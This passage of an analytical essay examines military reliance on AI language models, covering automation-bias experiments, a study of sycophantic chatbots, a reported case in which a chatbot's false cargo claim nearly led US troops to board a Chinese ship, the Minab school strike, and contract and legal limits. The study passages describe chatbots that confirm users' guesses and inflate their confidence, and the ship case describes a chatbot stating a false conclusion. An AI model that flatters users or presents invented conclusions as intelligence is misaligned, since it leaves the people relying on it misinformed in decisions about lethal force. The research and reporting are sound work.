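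The 80 percent figure could be too high for the military, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves, which made them unusually easy to accept, and because a wrong answer hurt nobody. It could also be too low, because a careful participant could solve every puzzle from the question alone. A military reviewer can't tell from a sentence whether a building is empty and has to look for evidence elsewhere.

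The second experiment bears on Khlaaf's argument that reviewers defer because they are rushed. About half of its 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no limit. Rushed people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those with no limit, so the timer did not make them noticeably more likely to defer. But it reduced the share of wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one by about 12 percentage points, to 6 percent.

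This is slightly better news for the military than it sounds, because an officer who doubts a file can hold the strike without knowing the truth. But deference was already very high without the timer, so giving reviewers more time may achieve little unless they use it to check.

### The Princeton experiment on agreeable chatbots

A chatbot can also mislead a reviewer without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They asked 557 people recruited online, again not a military sample, to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another example.

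The rule was that all three numbers were even. Somebody who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from the example 8, 10, 12, because it fits both the guess and the real rule. The example 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is too narrow.

Batista and Griffiths gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. When it took its examples from a random list, regardless of the person's guess, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With its ordinary behavior, only 5.9 percent did, close to the 8.4 percent in the group whose chatbot was told to confirm the guess. People's confidence rose by a similar amount in these last two groups. The researchers had not planned the comparison with random examples in advance, but the difference is large. GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and newer ones may agree with their users less.

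The researchers also show mathematically why even a perfectly rational person would fall for this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a site is military and asks a model for evidence that it is. The model finds three passages that fit, and the analyst considers each one twice as likely to exist if the site is military. The odds start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and double three times:

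1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, or a probability of 12/13 ≈ 92 percent

But the model picked those passages because they fit the analyst's belief. If it would have found three such passages whether or not the belief was true, they are not evidence for it, and the probability should have stayed at 60 percent. The analyst could check every quotation against its source, find them all accurate, and still be far too confident.

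Defense One reports that Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said language models also remove signals about who wrote a text, which can make the user's job harder. An analyst may trust a report less because its author writes vaguely or repeats rumors. A model's smooth summary can remove that clue while keeping every fact.

### Experiments on identifying targets

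Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to military work. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked them to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a human or an AI aid, and could then change their minds.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect leveled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. How people used the advice also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the aid was said to be. The researchers argued that the general public could reasonably stand in for military personnel because those who identify aircraft are fairly junior and need no special political knowledge. This argument doesn't account for military training, which is meant to change how people behave.

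Kahn and colleagues then gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, the only military subjects in any of these experiments. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study, and they generally trusted the algorithm about as much as they should have.

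This is the best evidence for the Pentagon's confidence in its people, and a reason not to assume that everyone in uniform will defer to AI. But the cadets were students with no target list to get through, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. They also took it at least two years after the public did, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in that time, so the later date, rather than West Point, may explain some of the difference. The researchers say they can't prove that training caused the difference.

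Participants in both studies answered before they saw any advice, so they could compare it with their own opinion. An analyst who opens a file and reads a model's summary usually sees the machine's answer first, and could defer to it considerably more than the participants did.

### A report with 40 claims

An example shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose that a model writes intelligence reports with 40 factual claims each, and that each claim has a 0.5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a report contains at least one false claim is then 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 percent. If reviewers catch a share c of the false claims and correct them, the chance that a report still contains one is:

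1 − (1 − 0.005 × (1 − c))^40

| Share of false claims caught | Reports out of 1,000 that still contain one |
|---|---|
| None | 182 |
| 20 percent | 148 |
| 50 percent | 95 |
| 90 percent | 20 |
| 99 percent | 2 |

Reviewers who catch 90 percent of false claims let about 20 bad reports in 1,000 through, and those who catch half let through about 95. The 20 percent row corresponds to the share of wrong answers that people rejected in the first Wharton experiment. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not measurements of any military system, and most of the false claims would probably be harmless.

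Real errors may also come in clusters. On these assumptions, 1,000 reports contain 200 false claims on average. If errors came in groups of five, as when a model misreads a map and gets five related facts wrong, those 200 claims might fall in only 40 reports. Clustering could help an alert reviewer, who finds one error and then distrusts the rest of the report, but not an exhausted reviewer who misses all five.

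A full review takes 40 minutes at one minute per claim, and only one claim in 200 is false. Few people stay careful through hours of finding nothing wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

A better model could therefore lead to more undetected errors. Suppose that an upgrade halves the share of false claims to 0.25 percent, but reviewers relax and catch only 50 percent of them, down from 90 percent. The number of reports with an undetected false claim would rise from 20 in 1,000 to about 49. The better model may still be worth using, but the military can't assume that its reviewers will stay as careful as they were with the old one.

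### The congressional hearing of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough when AI leaves less time to intervene, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the official page for the hearing, lists the witnesses as Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

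None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or an AI company, so none officially defended the military's current safeguards. Neither the Pentagon nor any AI company supplied documents listed in the hearing record. The record includes a joint statement, published by Amnesty International in June, calling for companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain.

In June, Brown's organization, Human Rights Watch, had argued that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't then use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats having only a few seconds as unavoidable. The enemy sometimes sets the pace, as in missile defense, but a force attacking fixed buildings can usually choose how fast to act.

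The closest thing to an official answer came at a different hearing four months earlier. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House Armed Services subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that the military's AI tools amplify human judgment and had cut the time for coordinating targeting from weeks to hours. That figure covers the whole process, so it does not show how much time anyone spends comparing claims with their sources, though hours would be ample for checking one file.

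The hearing record also contains a 2024 article from +972 Magazine about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify targets in Gaza. Early reporting suggested operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, giving operators more time would not have prevented the errors, because the commanders had already decided to tolerate a certain number.

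### People without AI also err and tire

A defender of the Pentagon can reply that the tired officer would still be tired without the computer. The Wharton results support this. In the second experiment, people working without the chatbot got 46.9 percent of the puzzles right with unlimited time and 32.6 percent with the 30-second limit. Regular chatbot users under the same limit got 71.3 percent right when the chatbot was accurate, but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

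Whether the chatbot helps overall depends on how often it is right. In the first experiment, if p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot was accurate, its users would do as well as people working alone when:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

This gives p ≈ 0.36, so if people behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, any chatbot right more than about 36 percent of the time would have raised their scores. "Cognitive surrender" to a very accurate model can therefore produce better answers than careful thought without one. But the puzzles were hard for people and easy for a computer, and analysts reading 20 reports in their own field would do much better without a chatbot than the participants did.

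The same reasoning applies to Michael's point that people make fatal mistakes too. If a model gets 0.5 percent of claims wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, 0.25 percent of the claims that reach the commander are false. Even with this weak review, the model would reduce errors if analysts working alone got 1 percent of claims wrong, but it would increase errors if they got only 0.1 percent wrong.

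An experiment could settle whether human reviewers catch the errors in a given task. Researchers could reuse the cases from an accuracy test of the model and would plant errors in some of its summaries. They would randomly assign experienced analysts to work with or without the model, using the same reports and deadline. They would then count the serious errors in the finished files, including errors that analysts introduced and correct claims they wrongly rejected. They would run the test at both the start and end of a long shift.

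This wouldn't need a huge trial. If the true figures were 95 and 20 bad reports in 1,000, two groups of 200 reports would contain about 19 and four bad ones. Keeping the exercise realistic would be harder, since people who know they are being tested on errors will look for them.

The experiment should also run for months, because reviewers may lose the skill they need over time, and a comparison on the first day would not show this. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it.

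### What has helped reviewers

In the third Wharton experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without money or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 percent versus 88 percent, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The design can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback.

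Soldiers already have reasons to care about being right, but they seldom get immediate feedback. The military could provide it by inserting known errors into practice files and telling reviewers at once which ones they missed. Airports similarly add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

Training probably helps, but the evidence is indirect because neither target-identification study randomly assigned people to a course in AI. If the pattern in the 2023 survey reflects cause and effect, a short introduction could do harm by making wary beginners overconfident. The cadets had a structured program on working with AI, along with military training, which is much more than an online module provides.

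The Princeton experiment suggests that reviewers need evidence that hasn't been tailored to them by the model. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to challenge their guesses, 14.1 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those given random examples. An analyst could apply this by reading a few randomly picked original reports as well as those the model cites. This would also give the analyst some chance of finding a report that the summary left out.

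None of these experiments tested links to sources or a second reviewer. Shaw and Nave suggest showing users confidence scores or warnings of uncertainty, but did not test these measures.

A second reviewer adds protection only by checking separately, as with the officials who handled the false sentence about the empty building. In the example of the 40-claim reports, if two reviewers each catch half of the false claims and their misses are unrelated, together they would catch 75 percent, and the number of bad reports would fall from 95 in 1,000 to about 49. The second reviewer should therefore check the original sources without knowing what the first decided, which roughly doubles the work.

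It isn't clear that the Pentagon has put measures like these in place. In March, Defense One found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users sharp or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat told it that, given the pace and urgency, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". The official also guessed that the AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help the troops who used their models each day.

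## What happened in the 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran was the first in which the US military used AI on a large scale to select targets, and two incidents are relevant to the researchers' warning. American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false statement about it, but nobody died. A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than a hundred children. According to the published findings, it resulted from old data rather than a chatbot.

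### Claude and Maven in the war

The bombing began within hours of President Trump's 27 February order to stop using Anthropic's products. US forces used those products in the attack, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). In his All-In interview a week later, Emil Michael acknowledged that Anthropic was "deeply embedded" in the department, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had done more than its rivals to win such customers by sending engineers to work alongside them. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* mentions an internal Pentagon memo suggesting that Anthropic's AI also had a role in nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare.

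During the air campaign, the U.S. military used Claude within the Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the team pushed to expand it from image recognition to a digital map of the whole battlefield. Maven now searches material from satellites, drones, data brokers and social media for people and objects of interest. According to the Brennan Center, the military uses Claude to speed up this analysis, produce other kinds of intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios.

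A target in Maven may therefore combine a location from a database, a vehicle count from an image classifier and a paragraph from Claude. If the target is a mistake, knowing that it came through Maven is not enough to identify which part was wrong.

Press accounts of the war often fail to distinguish these parts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, says "the software" generated hundreds of strike coordinates, which helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Futurism writes that the military attacked over 3,000 targets using intelligence gathered by Claude. The Decoder gives a similar figure, also from The Wall Street Journal, but only as the number of targets hit in the first days.

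A language model could suggest a target, supply its coordinates or gather intelligence about it without doing the other two. The safest conclusion is that Claude helped prepare a large number of targets in some way. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many of the software's suggestions people rejected, which would be a better measure of human review than the number of targets hit.

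### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, in the middle of the war. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military quickly made plans to intercept the ship, but the information about its cargo was false.

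The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs US special operations in Asia and the Pacific. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) retells how the analyst produced it. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

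The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to reports in that format and apparently mistook this one for conventional intelligence. Writing the report by hand would also have given the analyst a reason to go back to the manifest.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which four people familiar with the episode described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board.

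Later accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In CNN's story, officials "dug deeper" into a report that the analyst had written, so the Post probably misread CNN's sentence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* agrees with CNN that the analyst missed the error, and adds that commanders treated the report as accurate. The difference matters because in the Post's version the first human check worked, though rather late, while in CNN's version it failed and a later check caught the error.

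One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The source was in a position to know that the report was false, but the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding party would have seen the cargo and learned that the report was wrong. The danger was that the crew would resist or that China would respond with force before anyone had sorted out the mistake. If the same report had led to an airstrike on the ship, nobody could have checked the cargo first.

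The claim may also have been easy to believe. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article opposed to AI targeting, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in December 2025 and seized Chinese-made parts that officials thought were bound for Iran's missile program. An officer who remembered that operation would have had less reason to be surprised by a second suspicious cargo a few months later. The newsletter's explanation of the chatbot's error is speculation.

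### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and published accounts do not name the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the ship's destination is also unknown. According to The Maritime Executive, it continued on its commercial voyage.

The name of the chatbot the analyst used is not public either. The involvement of signals intelligence strongly suggests that the tool was on a classified network. Claude was the longest-established commercial model on those networks, but this is weak evidence that it made the mistake, because the military also has its own tools. A former senior official told CNN, in a remark quoted by Brittiney V., that the internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, even the name of the tool might not identify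 the underlying model.

It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have invented the nuclear components, or it may have misread a real item on the manifest, such as a pump or valve with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Either would count as a hallucination in the broad sense. Comparing the answer with the manifest would expose an invented item at once, but anyone who did not know the equipment might not notice that a valve had been misread.

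Schuler reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command did not immediately respond to Agence France-Presse, whose story The Straits Times carried. The case therefore depends on anonymous sources, but it is fairly credible because several of them agreed on the main events and no official appears to have denied the story.

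### Earlier errors and the lack of a common standard

CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, so the ship was apparently not a unique case. Published accounts do not say how many errors there were, what the chatbots were doing or whether anyone was hurt, so they give no idea of the rate. Press reports are also a poor sample, because they tend to leave out errors that analysts catch at their desks and can't include errors that nobody notices.

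The sources also warned that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. More broadly, Schuler says the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying the output of their AI systems. The Pentagon's AI ethics principles are sound aims, but analysts also need to know what to check in a chatbot's answer before sending it on.

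The lack of a common standard matters most when a report leaves the office that produced it. The ship was in the Middle East, which is Central Command's area, but the analyst worked for a Pacific headquarters. If one headquarters makes its analysts check every AI-written sentence against a source and another does not, an officer who receives reports from both can't tell which ones to trust less. The ship report evidently had no clear AI label either, because officials learned that AI had helped write it only when they investigated.

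A short common rule could require analysts to mark any passage that AI wrote and cite a document for each factual claim. Under that rule, every reader of the ship report would have known to look at the manifest. Each command could still set stricter rules for its more dangerous work.

### The school in Minab

In late February a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The strike must have come very early in the war, which began only after Trump's order of 27 February. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible.

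The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, says the school strike killed an estimated 120 children. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 18 March 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150. Both figures could be right, because the lower one covers only children.

The error was several years old by the time of the attack. The United States had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. According to The New York Times, the imagery was seven years old, so it dated from about the time of the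 analyst's note.

The Los Angeles Times found wider problems with the data that predated the Pentagon's chatbots. The central database goes back to the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed to long-standing deficiencies in the system. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

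Human checks did not make up for it. Commanders decide what to strike and must tell military objects from civilian ones, but target vetting, a separate process that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them.

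Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He thought targeting had declined as a career during two decades when the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for both the old database and its replacement, did not directly address the flaws. A spokesperson said in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

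Captain Hawkins of Central Command had described the choice of targets as a rigorous legal process. That may well be true, but even a careful legal review can approve an unlawful target if the facts in the file are false, wherever they came from. For example, a lawyer might approve a strike on a "naval facility" without knowing that it is now a school.

### Whether a language model was at fault in Minab

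No published finding attributes the strike to a language model's error. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. Air Force Times reported that people briefed on the preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The Los Angeles Times report later gave the technical reasons. Some of these sources may have wanted to protect a program they worked on, but the accounts are consistent, and the old database entry is enough to explain the strike.

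They do not rule out that Maven or Claude handled the target. Claude was part of Maven when the campaign opened. Three senators who wrote to the Pentagon in September cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

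If the reports are right and Claude summarized the entry for a planner, it would have called the school a naval facility, which was false but matched the database. Few engineers would call this a hallucination, because the model would have repeated its source correctly. A model with a perfect score on a test of answering from documents would have made the same error, so using one would not have saved the school.

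A lower hallucination rate would therefore not by itself make targeting safe, because some errors come from old data. If 1 percent of the entries in a target database are out of date, and a model garbles another 0.5 percent when it summarizes them, about 15 of 1,000 target summaries will be wrong. Even if the model made no mistakes, about 10 would still be wrong. These percentages are assumptions, and nobody has published real ones for the database or for Claude.

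AI could also have contributed even without stating anything false, if it raised the number of targets so much that reviewers had too little time for each. Investigators have not reported that this happened at Minab. The entry had already gone uncorrected through several reviews and the years since 2019, so wartime speed can't be the whole explanation.

Some targeting experts instead want more AI. They told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon moved in this direction after the Times article, announcing an initiative that uses AI agents.

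This is a good argument for the Pentagon. A program that had matched the 2019 note to the target entry might have saved the children in Minab. Even an unreliable tool suits this job, because an analyst could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes and would be no worse informed than before if the tool missed a school. This would no longer be true if staff began to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a building was not a school. The tool holding the 2019 note would also first have to be connected to the others, which is ordinary database work that needs no language model.

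### The two cases compared

| | Chinese ship, spring 2026 | School in Minab, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was a language model involved? | Yes, according to CNN's sources | Claude was part of Maven at the time, but no published finding shows that it handled this target |
| Was the model's output false? | Yes, it misidentified the cargo | Unknown; the false information was in an old database entry |
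| Who caught the error, and when? | Officials, just before the planned boarding | An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but nobody corrected the entry before the strike |
| Did anyone die? | No deaths reported | An estimated 120 children; more than 150 people according to Albergotti |

The ship incident matches the February warning much more closely. A chatbot working with classified material produced a false statement, a person accepted it, and armed forces began to act on it. Before September, critics could only describe this sequence as a possibility. The incident ended before anyone was hurt, and it does not show how often such errors happen.

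The strike on the school shows that the later steps can happen as well. One false fact about who used a building passed through the targeting process and led to a strike. The case closely resembles the imagined one of the empty building beside the missile site, except that the mistake came from people and databases. It would therefore be wrong to count the children killed in Minab as victims of a hallucination. But a false entry from a language model would get into the target database just as easily unless somebody checked it.

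### How critics and officials read them

Many people who reacted to CNN's story blamed humans more than the chatbot. Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026) quotes Patty Nieberg, a reporter at Task & Purpose, who wrote that AI would kill because "people are too lazy to check". Travis Akers, a retired Navy intelligence officer, accused the Pentagon of incompetence. Laziness is probably too simple an explanation, because the analyst was working during a war, for a department whose leaders were urging everyone to use AI, and had no common standard to follow.

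In *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, Ornedo (2026) blames Hegseth's January strategy. The strategy encouraged this kind of experiment, but CNN did not report that the analyst was acting on it. An analyst with access to a chatbot could have made the same mistake without the strategy.

The three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defense spending subcommittee, respectively. They asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine both incidents. In their letter, they distinguish between the two, referring to "potential AI-hallucination" in the ship report and to outdated data in Minab.

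Officials have not said how they interpret the ship incident. People looked at the evidence and stopped the operation, so a defender of the Pentagon could fairly say that the system worked. But nobody has explained why they looked. If they looked more closely because of the risk of a clash with China, one of a thousand Iranian targets on a busy day might not get the same attention.

Checking every target that carefully may be more practical than it sounds. If tracing the facts behind one target took an hour, 125 people could check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift. That is a lot of trained analysts, particularly if Shanahan is right about the shortage, but the US military could find them if it made the work a priority. Many targets are also on file long before a war, so analysts could do much of the checking in peacetime.

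Officials can point out that early suspicion of Claude over the Minab strike has not been borne out. Albergotti describes critics who were eager to blame AI in the first days after the strike, and later findings support his sources. But this defense of the software undermines the Pentagon's main assurance about it, that human review will catch language models' errors. If humans were to blame for the strike on the school, then human review failed to catch a much simpler error that an analyst had already noticed.

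No American authority appears to have attributed any death to a language model's hallucination, in this war or elsewhere. That is limited reassurance, because the military does not routinely record what AI contributed to each strike. After the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, it could not say whether AI had played any part. Inspectors general with full access could find out more about the analyst's case and the Minab target if the records survive. The analyst's chat history would show which model answered, what the analyst asked and which documents the model was given. Maven's history of the Minab target would show whether Claude ever wrote or ranked anything about the building.

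## Who sets the limits on military use

AI companies, the Pentagon and Congress have all written or proposed limits on military AI. Most concern which jobs a model may do or who must approve an attack. None of the public ones sets a maximum error rate for a model.

### Usage policies and the lawful-use standard

A company's ban on the military using its model to choose targets does not reduce how often the model hallucinates in other tasks. The ban prevents a deadly error only if it covers the task in which the error would occur and the military obeys it.

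The lawful-use standard has a different gap because the law does not set a minimum accuracy for the model. An officer may lawfully ask a model to summarize twenty reports whether it makes a serious mistake in one summary out of ten or one out of 10,000, although the law may forbid what the officer does next.

Companies can also enforce their limits with software. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that screen how people use a model, and said these would let it independently verify that the Pentagon was respecting its limits. A classifier could probably detect a request to steer a weapon, but it could not detect a model's false statement that a building is empty, because it has no more information about the building than the model does.

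### What the public contract terms would have done

The strictest known terms are in Anthropic's earlier contract, which Emil Michael told Pirate Wires barred the military from using the company's models to plan strikes. That rule would have allowed the summary of the missile site but not its use in planning the attack. The distinction must have been hard to enforce in practice, since Claude was running inside Maven.

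By February 2026, Anthropic was insisting on only two limits: no fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans. Neither applies to a summary of foreign intelligence that an officer reads before approving a strike.

OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, reached that month, has similar limits and adds one on high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or to make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules. An officer who believes the false summary and approves the strike complies with both conditions. OpenAI also keeps its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That may keep ChatGPT out of a drone, but an analyst using it through the cloud can still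 receive a false summary.

Two of OpenAI's other terms might have helped. It promised to send engineers with security clearances to work with the government, and one of them might notice that a model was inventing details. On 2 March, it also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. This restriction was meant to prevent domestic surveillance, but it would also have kept the models away from some intelligence summaries. It would not have covered analysts at a military command, like the one who wrote the report on the Chinese ship.

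Even less is public about the May agreements with eight companies. The Pentagon's announcement gave only the phrase "lawful operational use", which Lauren Kahn told DefenseScoop was a smart way to acknowledge public anxiety about military AI. The phrase may reassure people who worry about illegal uses, but it doesn't address false answers. The unpublished contracts may contain more.

| Terms | Main limits made public | Effect on the false summary |
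|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier contract, as Michael describes it | No planning of strikes, among other bans | Allowed the summary but barred its use in planning the strike |
| Anthropic's position in February 2026 | No fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance | None |
| OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 | No domestic surveillance; no directing autonomous weapons or taking over high-stakes decisions where the rules require a person | None, unless one of its engineers noticed the error |
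| The agreements of May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | None |

### The vendor's knowledge and the Pentagon's authority

Michael objects that a company that adds its own rules takes decisions away from elected officials. Dario Amodei replied, in a CBS interview quoted by Pirate Wires, that the law had not caught up with AI and that, for now, the companies were "on the front line".

A company knows how its model performed in tests, what changed since the last version, and which kinds of questions it tends to guess at. But the company may know very little about how the model handles classified reports or what a commander would lose without it. The company's knowledge gives the Pentagon good reason to listen, but it does not entitle the company to decide which operations go ahead.

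Emelia Probasco, one of the researchers who want narrow jobs for language models, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would have had reason to object if Anthropic had insisted on its own rules. She hoped the company had instead been asking what the military was trying to do, and how to help it do that safely with a technology that "fails in unpredictable ways".

A contract could require OpenAI to hand over its test results, list the tasks for which it considers the model unfit, and give notice of changes. Commanders would still decide how to use the model. OpenAI's engineers may already do some of this informally, but the company's published terms do not require it.

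A single company's veto is weak because the Pentagon can go to a competitor, as it did within hours of breaking with Anthropic. As part of the break, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a rule that SecurityWeek says was designed to stop foreign adversaries from harming national security systems. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel one made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, an argument unrelated to how often the models are wrong.

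### The duty to verify targets

The law of war applies whatever software an officer has used. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not.

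The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* still requires feasible precautions. Since a 2023 revision, it has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives.

The duty to verify applied directly to the school in Minab, because the building itself was the target. In the missile site example, the occupied building is next to the target, so the attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians nearby, and must not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A planner who wrongly believes the building is empty will underestimate that harm.

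"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A force planning to bomb a fixed site can usually spare a minute to read the source passage for a claim. AI could make the duty more demanding. If software links every sentence in a summary to its source, an officer who didn't open the link will find it harder to argue that checking was impracticable.

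The duty leaves much uncovered. Lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an officer who had good reason to trust a false report may have broken no law, even if the attack killed the people in the building. The law also gives no figure for how reliable a source must be, and investigators usually apply it only after the attack. It doesn't govern everything that armed forces do on the basis of a report, either. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship, for instance, was not an attack in the ordinary sense and would mainly have come under other rules.

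A defense official told the news outlet NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. This is legally correct and gives officers a reason to check the tool's output, but it does not make a plausible false sentence easier to notice. The chain of command also includes the people who chose the tool and decided how much time operators would have to check its output.

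### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers a chatbot

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

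Computer advice can fall within the directive if it is part of how a weapon works. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, or rank those already selected. A tank whose sensors draw the gunner's attention to other vehicles would probably qualify. A chatbot that summarizes reports on an analyst's computer almost certainly would not, because it is not part of a weapon in any ordinary sense. The directive does not mention chatbots, so this is an inference from its definitions. The testing clause in OpenAI's contract relies on the directive, so it probably does not cover the false summary either.

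Maven is a harder case because it helps find targets for the units that strike them, and a lawyer could argue that the software and the weapons form one system. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, write in *Defining Autonomy* that people still apply the category to the drone or munition that delivers the force. Bondar and Mande would extend it to the software that commands those weapons.

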